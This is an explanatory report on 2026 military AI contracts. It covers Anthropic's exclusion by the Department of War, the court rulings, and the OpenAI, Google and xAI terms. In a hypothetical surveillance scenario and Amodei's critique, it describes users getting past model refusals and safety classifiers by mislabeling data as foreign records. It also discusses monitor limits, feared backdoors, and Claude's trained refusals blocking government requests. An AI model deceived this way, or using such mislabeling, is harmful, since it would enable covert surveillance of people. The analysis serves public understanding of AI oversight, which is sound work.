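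The war with Iran showed how little Anthropic could see of the military's use of Claude. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that US Central Command had used Claude in its bombing campaign, including for "target identification". Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in an airstrike that killed 120 schoolchildren on the first day of the war. Biddle reports that Amodei did not know.

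An Anthropic executive once questioned a military use of Claude, but raised the question with a software vendor that supports the department's operations. The district court couldn't tell from the record whether the executive was worried about reliability, law or morality. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to it.

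In his memorandum justifying the department's break with Anthropic, Michael wrote that the company might try to disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", and that the model could contain backdoors. The district court found nothing in the record to explain how Anthropic could do this, and by August the government had backed away from the claim.

Anthropic can influence classified use mainly through training, before it delivers the model. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the company's exclusion under a different law. The majority stressed that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. At the hearing in May, according to Axios, Judge Gregory Katsas told the lawyers to forget about a "kill switch in real time",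 because the department would still worry that the model was unpredictable. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines".

The department and outside cloud providers test each new version of a model before approving it, so the department can check what Anthropic has trained into it. If they find an unwelcome restriction, they can keep the old version. Tests can't cover every prompt, so Claude could still refuse at a bad moment. But Anthropic couldn't trigger that refusal at the time, and probably wouldn't know about it until somebody told the company.

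The appeals court said the dispute over the operation left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed, but the district court noted that Amodei had already settled the matter. Anthropic asked the full appeals court for a rehearing in October, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November.

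### What OpenAI says it kept

OpenAI signed its classified agreement on February 27, 2026, the day the department broke with Anthropic. The wording OpenAI has published allows the department to use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes," with some limits. One limit bars the system from directing autonomous weapons by itself where the law, regulations or "Department policy" require human control. Under an amendment announced on March 2, the system "shall not be intentionally used" to monitor Americans within the United States.

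OpenAI says three practical arrangements back up this wording. The first is cloud-only deployment, which means the models run on servers and OpenAI does not install them on "edge devices" (hardware in the field, such as a drone's computer). OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board. That is true of a weapon that must work when cut off from the network. A weapon with a reliable data link could in principle take instructions from a server, so OpenAI also needs its filters and contract terms to prevent that use.

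A second protection is the lab's control over the safety stack, meaning the filters and monitoring around its models. OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over this stack and can run and update classifiers to check independently whether anyone crosses its red lines. Anthropic had no comparable control for Claude Gov.

OpenAI also promises that cleared engineers will work alongside the government, with cleared safety and alignment researchers "in the loop". Biddle's contract documents confirm part of this. They provide for OpenAI engineers to be embedded with the military, including at combatant commands, to help government staff use the system. Those engineers' job is mainly to make the product work. OpenAI has not explained what its safety researchers may read, or whether one of them could halt a use.

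Some of these protections were unfinished when OpenAI announced them. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* reports that Connie LaRossa, OpenAI's head of US national security policy, said in the week after the deal that the terms of the safeguards "are still being negotiated". The two sides had allowed three months to settle open questions, including the technical safety mechanisms. The terms they settled on are not public. OpenAI did not provide specific contract language when The Intercept asked in March, and the government later redacted the whole section on system oversight.

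Trump's June memorandum calls for contracts to require government approval for material changes. The department could count a stricter classifier as a material change, in which case OpenAI would no longer have full discretion over its safety stack.

### Google's and xAI's terms

In April 2026, Google signed a classified agreement that amended its existing $200 million contract. The Information obtained details of the terms, and other outlets repeated them. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026) quotes a statement that the system "should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States or for autonomous weapons unless people adequately supervise and control it.

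This wording is weaker than it looks. "Should not" normally expresses an expectation, whereas "shall not" creates a duty. The condition about human oversight may apply to surveillance as well as weapons. If it does, an agency could argue that mass surveillance of Americans is acceptable as long as a person supervises it.

Two other reported clauses leave Google with little power to act. Under one, Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". The other, quoted by Schoon in *Google’s updated Pentagon deal uses Gemini for ‘any lawful government purpose’*, requires Google to "assist in adjusting its AI safety settings and filters at the government's request". So if Google's filter blocks a request, the government can ask Google to help loosen the filter.

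OpenAI had asked the department to offer OpenAI's terms to every lab. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* describes Google's contract as more permissive than OpenAI's, so either the department didn't offer Google those terms or Google didn't insist on them.

The only reasonably well-established term of xAI's agreement is the standard of use. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported that xAI had accepted "all lawful use", and that a Defense Department official had confirmed the company signed an agreement for classified systems. xAI did not comment. Nothing public establishes whether xAI can monitor or block requests, or whether it asked to. It may not have wanted many limits. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that xAI had bid in a Pentagon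 contest for autonomous drone software, while OpenAI had limited its part in the contest to translating voice commands.

### One request at four labs

Suppose an analyst at a military command asks a model to map a foreign propagandist's contacts, using phone location data the command bought. Thousands of the phones turn out to belong to people in the United States. The analyst asks the model to group these people by whom they meet, and then to report any changes each week. No single request looks alarming, but the command is now monitoring Americans.

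Anthropic's terms in early 2026 allowed the analyst to begin this work, because the usage policy permitted foreign intelligence analysis. Claude might refuse the later requests if it identified them as mass surveillance. If it didn't refuse, the monitor would record a risk score that only the government could read. Anthropic would find out from a contractor, an official or a newspaper, if at all. It could then object that the command had broken the ban on mass surveillance and decline to supply the next model, but the model already on the network would keep running.

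OpenAI has a better chance of noticing. One of its classifiers might flag the weekly reports, and a cleared employee could investigate. If OpenAI controls its safety stack as fully as it says, it could block the next report. It would then have to decide whether the command had broken the contract. The command could argue that it meant to study a foreigner and picked up the Americans by accident. That would be hard to believe once the analyst had asked for weekly updates, and OpenAI would have good grounds to terminate the contract because the March amendment prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring".

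At Google, it isn't clear that anyone would see the requests. If a filter blocked them, the command could ask Google to adjust the filter, and Google would have to help. Google could reply that the system "should not be used" this way, but it couldn't veto the work if the command's lawyers had found it lawful and an officer was supervising it.

There is no public evidence that anyone at xAI would notice either. The only known restriction in its agreement is that the use must be lawful, and the customer's own lawyers would be the first to judge whether it is.

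With all four labs, the people most likely to notice are government employees, such as the analyst's supervisor or whoever reads the logs. Wei and Shu would add a layer of state-owned software that logs each prompt, the model version and any human intervention, and sends doubtful cases to more senior reviewers. No model output could trigger an operation by itself. The logs would make it much easier for an inspector to reconstruct how the analyst's project had drifted, but they would help a lab's safety team only if the government chose to share them.

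### Is OpenAI's design enforceable?

OpenAI says its red lines are "more enforceable" than Anthropic's were. The district court's findings support that claim with respect to technical powers. Anthropic had stricter promises on paper but no way to see or prevent a violation.

Amodei disagreed in a memo to Anthropic's staff on the day of OpenAI's deal. He wrote that this kind of safeguard was "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military settings. He didn't base the percentages on any measurement, but he gave a technical argument. A model can't reliably detect whether a human is supervising its work, whether the records it is analyzing belong to Americans, or whether the customer bought them from a dubious source. A user can often get past a refusal by giving the model false information about the data.

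In the example above, an analyst who labeled the file as foreign phone records might get past both the model's training and a classifier reading the same text, which is a serious problem with relying on classifiers alone. The label would be less likely to mislead a cleared researcher who could ask the command where the data came from, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether any of its researchers can do that.

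The objection applies to Anthropic too, because a user could get past Claude's trained refusals in the same way. Amodei was also attacking a rival that had just won the contract Anthropic lost. Fortune (2026) reports that he later apologized for the memo, which even people sympathetic to Anthropic had criticized.

Amodei was also suspicious of the motives behind such safeguards. He wrote that Palantir had offered both labs a classifier that would supposedly block certain uses, and that Palantir seemed to think Anthropic's real problem was a few unhappy employees who needed placating. A person familiar with OpenAI's plans told The Information that the company wasn't using Palantir for its defense work.

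Lawyers were more worried about the contract's wording. They told the Financial Times that terms such as "intentional" and "deliberate" could still let the government monitor Americans incidentally. Anthropic raised a similar risk in its own negotiations, warning the department that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended", which a ban on intentional surveillance wouldn't cover.

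OpenAI's wording on purchased data, though, is better than its critics might expect. Amodei said that near the end of Anthropic's negotiations, the department offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about analyzing "bulk acquired data". OpenAI's amendment expressly prohibits deliberately monitoring Americans through commercially acquired personal information. Amodei wrote his memo three days before OpenAI announced that amendment, so his criticism doesn't address it.

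The clause on autonomous weapons has a different weakness. It depends partly on the department's own policy, and Amodei pointed out that Hegseth could change that policy alone. OpenAI replies that its contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes wouldn't loosen its limits. The published wording only partly supports this. It gives a date for the department's directive on autonomous weapons in a sentence about testing, but the sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" without a date. If Hegseth relaxed the policy, OpenAI would have to argue that the contract still meant the old one. Unpublished parts of the contract may settle the point.

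OpenAI's design would probably work best against crude misuse, such as an officer openly asking for files on American protesters. It offers much less protection when the user disguises the data or the department's lawyers have already approved the work.

### Should a lab be able to stop a lawful use?

Many officials think a lab should have no power to stop a classified use. They argue that military commanders answer to an elected president, while nobody elected the head of an AI company. In January, Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services. In February, he told Anthropic's representatives that the department's other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over it.

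The appeals court's majority took a similar view of the risks. Katsas wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance them (quoted in Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). The majority also took seriously Hegseth's fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

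Michael gave a more specific example of the department's fear in a court declaration. He said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time for permission to go beyond one of the company's limits. That requirement would have given Anthropic power over particular operations. But the district court found no evidence that the company had sought any restriction on operational decisions other than its usage policies.

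Anthropic accepted much of the government's principle. In a public statement on February 26, Amodei agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. The company wanted to set out in advance two uses for which it wouldn't supply Claude. The department could buy another model for those uses, as the district court accepted. On this view, a lab can refuse to take part in an operation without deciding whether it goes ahead.

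Some critics of military AI are also uncomfortable with companies setting limits on war. Heidy Khlaaf told Biddle it was worrying that private corporations had power over decisions that are "ultimately state obligations", including which guardrails to place on a military's use of AI. She still objected to models with few safeguards. Her concern is compatible with strict limits set by a public body.

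The government's argument is strongest when elected legislators have written the rules, but the department itself wrote some of the relevant rules here and can change them without a vote in Congress. A contract negotiated in private is also a poor substitute for a public law on surveillance. Lawfare has warned that procurement is gradually displacing more accountable ways of making policy, such as rules open to public comment.

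Congress could give the labs' contracts more force without giving the labs a veto. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed a "five-second rule" for AI weapons, which would give the person approving a strike at least a few seconds to think. If Congress passed it, a strike that broke the rule would no longer be a "lawful use" under any lab's contract. But as of April, Congress was far from passing guardrails for military AI, according to Axios.

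### What authority do safety teams have?

Public accounts of these deals describe what the companies can do, but seldom who inside them decides. At Anthropic, Amodei himself negotiated with Michael, and the company's head of policy, Sarah Heck, joined him at the meeting with Hegseth. Amodei told the department that Claude's training and testing had shown it wasn't safe for the two uses in dispute, so the people who did that testing may have had a good deal of influence. The district court's order doesn't indicate that they had formal authority over the contract.

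Of the four, only OpenAI has publicly promised its safety researchers a role once the model is in use. It says they will "help improve systems over time", which is different from approving or stopping uses. Altman called the deal "definitely rushed", and it isn't known whether the safety team reviewed it first.

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, complained publicly that Google "can't veto usage" and was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Hundreds of employees had urged the company to refuse classified work, but it signed anyway. Google's safety staff may have reviewed the terms in private. There appears to be no public evidence about the role of xAI's safety team.

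Safety staff may have more influence before a use begins. Under the July 2025 contracts, labs can receive briefings on the department's missions and plans, and data for testing models on military tasks. Lab engineers and policy experts also take part in simulated exercises with the department. A safety researcher at a briefing or exercise could learn about a planned use early and argue against it. In March, the department was also planning a working group with leaders from the labs and cloud companies to discuss new capabilities and privacy.

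None of the published terms require the department to follow the advice it gets this way. No public record shows a safety team at any of the four labs stopping a classified use, although any such episode would probably be classified too.

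## What happens to a lab that insists on limits?

In 2026, Anthropic lost its business with the Department of Defense because it refused to drop two limits on military use. Its lawsuits made much of the dispute public, including emails between the two sides. They also led to two rulings, which split on whether the government may treat such a refusal as a threat to national security.

### From the first demand to the ultimatum

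In fall 2025, Anthropic and the department were discussing how to put Claude on the department's GenAI.mil portal. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

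Both bans had always been in Anthropic's terms for defense work. While they were in force, the department gave the company a Top Secret clearance and an award worth up to $200 million. Outside these negotiations, Anthropic's government customers had given it only positive feedback about Claude's performance.

Amodei and Michael exchanged draft contract language by email starting in December. Amodei wrote that the limits reflected what Anthropic knew about its models' "edge cases, and failure modes", not doubts about how the department ran its operations. He repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier. Anthropic also objected on principle, saying that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded".

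The argument became public in January, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memo requiring an "any lawful use" term in the department's AI contracts, and Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies. News reports soon described the negotiations.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. By Anthropic's undisputed account, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from other agencies and from the department's business partners. Alternatively, the department might obtain Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense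 needs.

These threats contradict each other, since one implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the other that it is essential to it. The Defense Production Act was arguably the greater threat to safety. Anthropic would lose customers under a designation but could still decide what to sell. Compulsion would have removed the written limits, though Claude's trained refusals would have remained unless the government could also force Anthropic to retrain the model. The government didn't carry out this threat, so nobody knows whether the law gives it that power.

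### The orders and the designation

Amodei refused on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted. The next afternoon, over an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave departments that already relied on it six months to stop, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help with the transition.

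A little over an hour later, Hegseth directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and declared that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

In *Anthropic vs. DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, illustrated how far these orders reached. Under them, the National Endowment for the Arts couldn't have used Claude to design its website. A company that ran its customer service chatbot on Claude couldn't have been a defense contractor, even if the chatbot had nothing to do with its military work.

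The department wrote its justification after Hegseth gave the order. Michael finished a four-page risk memo on Monday, March 2, the next business day, and Hegseth signed formal determinations under two laws on March 3. The next morning, Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the latest draft contract.

Anthropic and the department didn't reach a deal. On March 5, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by about September 1. The department seems to have missed that deadline for classified work, which it was still moving to other models in September. In the meantime, Hegseth expected Anthropic to keep supplying the product he had called a security risk. The company pointed out this contradiction to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit.

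### What the department feared

Michael argued in his memo that by setting terms stricter than the law, Anthropic was trying "to grant itself an operational veto". He wrote that the company became more dangerous as the negotiations went on, partly because it wanted a say in operations and used the talks for publicity. The district court found little evidence for some of these claims, but the department's objection to a supplier's veto doesn't depend on them.

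The department also feared that Anthropic might hide something in the model. Michael wrote that the department would have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party". After the government backed away from the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a running model, its lawyers focused on future versions, saying the company could "preemptively and surreptitiously" change a model's behavior to reflect the company's own moral judgments.

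Two of the three appeals judges took this seriously at the hearing in May. Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Axios reported that Judge Gregory Katsas said AI in three months would be "totally different from the AI of today". The department therefore can't establish what the next version will do by testing one version.

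This is a real problem, but it applies to every lab, and safety researchers face it too when they look for misalignment. The government conceded that Claude's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and said the difference was that it did not trust Anthropic. Lin noted that the department tested each new Claude model itself, and that its audit of the existing models for malicious changes had apparently found none.

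Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, made a more moderate case for the department on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump. Thayer accepted that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but objected to the uncertainty that arises when the military depends on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, but it doesn't justify banning Claude at an arts agency.

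### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Congress sends challenges under one of them directly to the D.C. Circuit. Judge Lin blocked the orders in her case on March 26. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. According to MeriTalk, the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war.

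Lin issued her final ruling on August 27, and the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the government on September 25.

| | Lin's court in California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, passed in 2010 | Section 4713, passed in 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a technology product |
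| Actions under review | Trump's ban, Hegseth's boycott and one designation | The exclusion of Claude from the department's supply chain |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Chance to respond | Anthropic should have had one beforehand | A prompt notice and a later chance were enough |

AEI's *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* noted after the early rulings that the split comes partly from the wording of the laws. Lin read the 2010 law as aimed at covert acts and hacks by hostile parties. She wrote that a supplier doesn't become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms, even if its stubbornness makes the department doubt its trustworthiness.

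The 2018 law does not name an adversary. Katsas, writing for the majority of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, relied on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude to stop it from doing certain tasks. The opinion also quotes Amodei's description of training that gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality". Anthropic considers this training a safety measure. The majority treated the built-in restrictions as evidence that Claude might not do what the department needed.

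Critics think the majority read the law too broadly. Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points when Congress's own statements described different threats. CCIA, a technology trade association, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a supply-chain risk.

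The judges also disagreed about motive, and the wording of the laws doesn't explain that disagreement. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. She cited Hegseth's complaint about the company's "master class in arrogance" and criticism in the memo of the company's dealings with the press. The D.C. Circuit held that the department had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for supporting regulation of AI.

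The timeline partly supports each court. Hegseth's ultimatum was about the contract, and he delivered it two days before Amodei's public refusal. If Anthropic had signed, it would probably have avoided the designation, whatever it said in public. But a contract dispute doesn't explain why the government punished the company so broadly. The department could have replaced Claude without involving civilian agencies or contractors' unrelated business, and the government's lawyers admitted that Hegseth's boycott had no basis in law.

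Lin also found that the department had skipped safeguards meant to catch mistakes. The law required it to consider milder measures, but it gave no sign of having done so. Its own rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while negotiating with the company he was assessing.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented from the D.C. Circuit's ruling. At the May hearing, she had said she saw no evidence of maliciousness and called the department's action "a spectacular overreach".

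On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On November 20, Morse wrote that the court would probably agree to a rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

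Until then, the department and its contractors can't use Claude for defense work. Contractors can still use it for other business, but some may choose not to. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Fear of losing defense contracts could preserve some of the boycott that Lin struck down. The government was also likely to appeal her ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

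### Did rivals accept the terms Anthropic refused?

Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had "many other vendors to choose from". By the end of April, OpenAI, xAI and Google had all signed classified agreements with broad "lawful use" terms.

Anthropic's refusal therefore didn't keep frontier AI off classified networks. It is less clear whether the department gained a model for the two uses Anthropic had ruled out. OpenAI's and Google's agreements contain some language against those uses, but xAI's has no known limit except the law.

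A lab that refuses alone may make a dangerous use more dangerous if the military turns to a less reliable model or a less careful supplier. The best reply is that a lab can't know this in advance, and that if Anthropic had agreed, no major supplier would have been publicly defending the limits. The public fight may also have helped improve other contracts. OpenAI announced its stronger wording on surveillance within days of Anthropic's exclusion, though the timing doesn't prove that one caused the other.

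Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court, as did former Defense Secretary Leon Panetta and a group of retired senior officers. In California, 38 employees of AI companies warned that the government's actions could "chill" professional debate about catastrophic misuse.

That warning describes what may be the most direct harm to safety. Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons partly because it had found that Claude wasn't reliable enough for them. If a lab expects to be punished for telling a military customer and the public that its model isn't ready, it has a reason to keep such findings quiet. Lin's ruling gives labs some protection against retaliation for what they say, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling gives little protection to a lab that turns its finding into a contract term.

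### How much leverage did Mythos give Anthropic?

Anthropic announced its Mythos model five weeks after the designation. News reports cited by the district court said that the White House budget office was preparing to let agencies use the model, and that NASA and the NSA, which is part of the Department of Defense, had begun deploying it.

Lin treated this interest as evidence that officials didn't really believe Anthropic would sabotage its models. It also shows that a lab with an unusually capable model can be hard to shut out completely. But Lin's March order had already blocked Trump's ban, so Mythos wasn't the only reason agencies were willing to deal with the company.

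Mythos did not lead the department to accept the two limits Anthropic had asked for in the contract talks or to restore Claude, and the department's lawyers kept defending the designation in court. Anthropic also gave national security customers some of its cybersecurity help for free, which suggests that it was trying to rebuild goodwill as well as use its leverage.

A powerful model can also attract more government control, as the June export order on Mythos 5 showed. Any leverage a lab gets from a technical lead will shrink as rivals catch up. If the department now keeps several suppliers ready, the next lab to insist on limits will be easier to replace than Anthropic was.

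### Did Anthropic change its safeguards?

There is no public evidence that Anthropic gave up either limit after losing the business. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cut its defense-related revenue by 50% to 100% and its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Over a hundred corporate customers contacted the company because they were worried about the designation, and one partner replaced Claude with a competing model for work with the Food and Drug Administration.

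Anthropic didn't bear the full cost, though, because Lin blocked most of the measures within a month. The government itself cited news reports of the company's growing revenue that spring. The episode shows that a lab can keep its limits with a court's protection, but we can't tell from it what Anthropic would have done if the losses had continued.

Anthropic made its larger concessions while it still hoped to keep the business. It had already loosened its usage policy for defense work and trained Claude Gov to refuse less, and in the negotiations it agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions. It seems to have loosened its safeguards more to secure a contract than in response to the punishment.

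The change was more complete for people using AI inside the department. When staff switched from Claude to another model, Anthropic's two written limits and whatever refusals it had trained into Claude no longer applied. Some replacements may be as cautious as Claude, but outsiders can't compare them.

The appeals ruling could also affect how labs train future models. Under the ruling, restrictions that a lab builds into its model can support a finding of security risk, even without proof of bad intent. A lab could respond by removing more refusals from its government models, or by giving the department a full list of the restrictions it has trained in. The list would be better for safety because it would address the fear of hidden restrictions while keeping the useful ones. But Anthropic had openly described much of its training, and the majority used that description against it. The ruling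 also relied on the contract dispute, so a lab that accepted the department's terms might be able to train in the same refusals without facing the same finding.

### How much was due to this administration?

Some of what happened to Anthropic could happen under any government. A military will want to use what it buys for anything the law allows, and it will prefer suppliers that agree. A lab that refuses will first face pressure to give up the limits it considers least important, and can then expect to lose the contract to a competitor.

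The punishment is much harder to blame on defense work in general. Lin accepted that the department could have chosen another supplier. The legal blog Notice & Comment contrasted the rarely used 2018 law with the ordinary procurement channels the department could have followed. Google withdrew from Project Maven in 2018, during Trump's first term, but remained free to seek government work and won one of the 2025 awards. The cases differ because Google chose to leave, while Anthropic wanted to stay on its own terms. Still, Google's case shows that a lab can turn down military work without the government treating it as an enemy.

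Anthropic's limits were already in place when defense agencies began using Claude under Biden in 2024, and the Trump administration worked with those limits for most of 2025. Particular officials chose to attack a "radical left, woke company" and to impose the ban at civilian agencies and the boycott, and a different president might not repeat those choices.

The D.C. Circuit's interpretation of the 2018 law could last longer. Unless the full court or the Supreme Court overturns it, a later defense secretary could use the same power against a different lab over a different limit.

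## Do defense contracts push labs to release models faster?

The Department of Defense wants new AI models within weeks of their release, and it has told its staff to remove rules that slow this down. It is much less clear that defense contracts make labs release models or train the next ones sooner than commercial competition already does.

A defense contract could speed up military adoption, model releases, or the training of new models without affecting the other two, and each carries a different risk. If the military adopts a released model too quickly, it may use the model for work that nobody has tested it on. If a lab releases a model too quickly, the public gets faults that more testing would have caught. If labs train each new generation too quickly, models may become dangerous before researchers know how to align them.

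### What the January 2026 memo demands

In an AI strategy memo issued on January 9, Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins" (Department of War, 2026). The same memo required "any lawful use" terms in AI contracts.

The "model parity" provision matters most to labs. Hegseth told the Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with vendors to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. He made this "a primary procurement criterion" for future purchases.

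The 30 days begin when the lab releases the model to the public, so it can test for longer beforehand without missing the deadline. Suppose a lab plans to release a model on March 1 but finds a fault and spends two months fixing it. The department's deadline moves from March 31 to May 31.

The deadline puts more pressure on the government variant, which may need its own training and safety checks. A careful lab could start this work before it releases the commercial model. If a lab starts late, it has a reason to cut the checks short, and few outsiders would be able to tell if it did.

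Hegseth also ordered monthly reports on how quickly seven "pace-setting projects" deploy their tools. One is GenAI.mil, and another builds AI agents for tasks from campaign planning to "kill chain execution". Each project had six months to give users a first demonstration. The memo also requires measures of usage and mission impact, but its unclassified text doesn't require a count of errors or accidents. Officials who have to report their speed every month, but not their mistakes, will naturally work hardest on speed.

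Hegseth created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. His list of "blockers" includes testing, certification and authorizations to operate (the security approvals software needs before it can run on a military network). He told officials to approach trade-offs between risks "as if we were at war".

Hegseth wrote in the memo that moving too slowly is a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment", but he didn't define "alignment". To an AI researcher, the phrase sounds like a decision to use models whose aims may be wrong. The surrounding sentences are about learning speed and adoption rates, so he may have meant agreement among military offices. On either reading, he was telling staff to go ahead with less checking.

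The memo's rule is reasonable for some uses. A model that makes occasional mistakes on travel forms can still save a lot of time, and waiting for a better one delays that benefit. But the same rule also applies to systems that help choose what to bomb, where it is much harder to defend.

### Which kind of speed does each provision affect?

| Provision | Speed it mainly affects | How it could influence a lab |
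|---|---|---|
| Latest models within 30 days of public release | Adoption | Less time to test a government variant |
| Monthly reports on deployment speed | Adoption | Officials may prefer suppliers that update often |
| A board that can waive approval rules | Adoption | Fewer outside checks on the lab's product |
| Funding based mainly on usage and mission impact | Adoption, and perhaps release | A lab with an older model may lose users to a rival |
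| More spending on computing power | Perhaps training | Extra demand for data centers |

Defense contracts are most likely to affect release speed through competition between suppliers. According to Vincent, Michael said in September that the department wants several models because the leading one changes every month, or even every week. He worried about depending on a model that "hadn't kept up with the frontier". He also said that Maven users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Anthropic's model and found Grok much faster than both. A lab that holds back a model for two more months of safety work may therefore lose military users to a rival that releases sooner.

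The memo makes switching suppliers easier by requiring systems whose parts the department can replace "at commercial velocity". This helps the military avoid depending on one company, but it also means a lab that delays a release can lose business to a competitor sooner.

Holland & Knight, a law firm that advises contractors, predicts in *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* that the memo may make contract awards depend more on how often a company updates its models and how willing it is to support unconstrained lawful uses. The firm sees a conflict with ordinary commercial guardrails and suggests that companies consider a "bifurcated product strategy", with separate products for defense and commercial customers. This would keep the military's schedule from affecting the commercial release, but the defense product would have fewer users to notice its faults.

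The provision on computing power has the weakest connection to training. Hegseth promised "substantial resources" for the department's own access to data centers, but he planned to draw on the hundreds of billions of dollars private investors were already spending. On this account, the military benefits from the commercial race more than it funds the race.

### How quickly did the department adopt new models?

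The department has moved more slowly than the memo's language suggests. In December 2025, officials said that ChatGPT and Grok would soon join Gemini on GenAI.mil. In June, OpenAI expected ChatGPT to arrive the next month, according to *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026). It arrived on August 31. An official told Vincent that day that the department was "moving at wartime speed", though Tucker described months of security testing before the launch.

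This suggests that some approval barriers remained after the memo. It doesn't prove that the department will miss its 30-day target for later models, because adding a new supplier takes longer than updating an existing one.

Slow military adoption weakens the pressure on labs to release models faster. A lab gains little from releasing a model a week earlier if a military customer then takes months to install it. The pressure will grow if the department gets closer to its target.

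### What happened to military testing?

Military testers are supposed to catch problems that a lab missed, but several of the offices responsible are short of staff. The department set up an office in 2022 to oversee responsible use of AI. By February 2026, it had filled only three of its ten authorized positions, according to a Government Accountability Office review described in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The memo had come out only a month earlier, so it probably didn't cause most of the vacancies. But Hegseth was demanding faster deployment when this office had very few people to oversee it.

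The department had also halved its independent weapons-testing office. In July, Scanlon (2026) reported in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that the watchdog had found workforce cuts were letting weapons reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls" in how well they worked and survived. The next month, Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the department was ending the office's public reports. The department said the cuts to the office would save money, while critics expected costly mistakes.

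These findings cover weapons in general, so they matter most for AI that becomes part of a weapon or helps plan an attack. A chatbot for office work would normally go through different checks.

The rules have also become easier to change. Hegseth ordered the department's AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with his memo. The new board can't waive requirements that Congress wrote into law, such as the one for an AI security framework. But the directive on testing autonomous weapons is the department's own policy, so the memo's wording would allow the board to waive parts of it. There appears to be no public list of what the board has waived.

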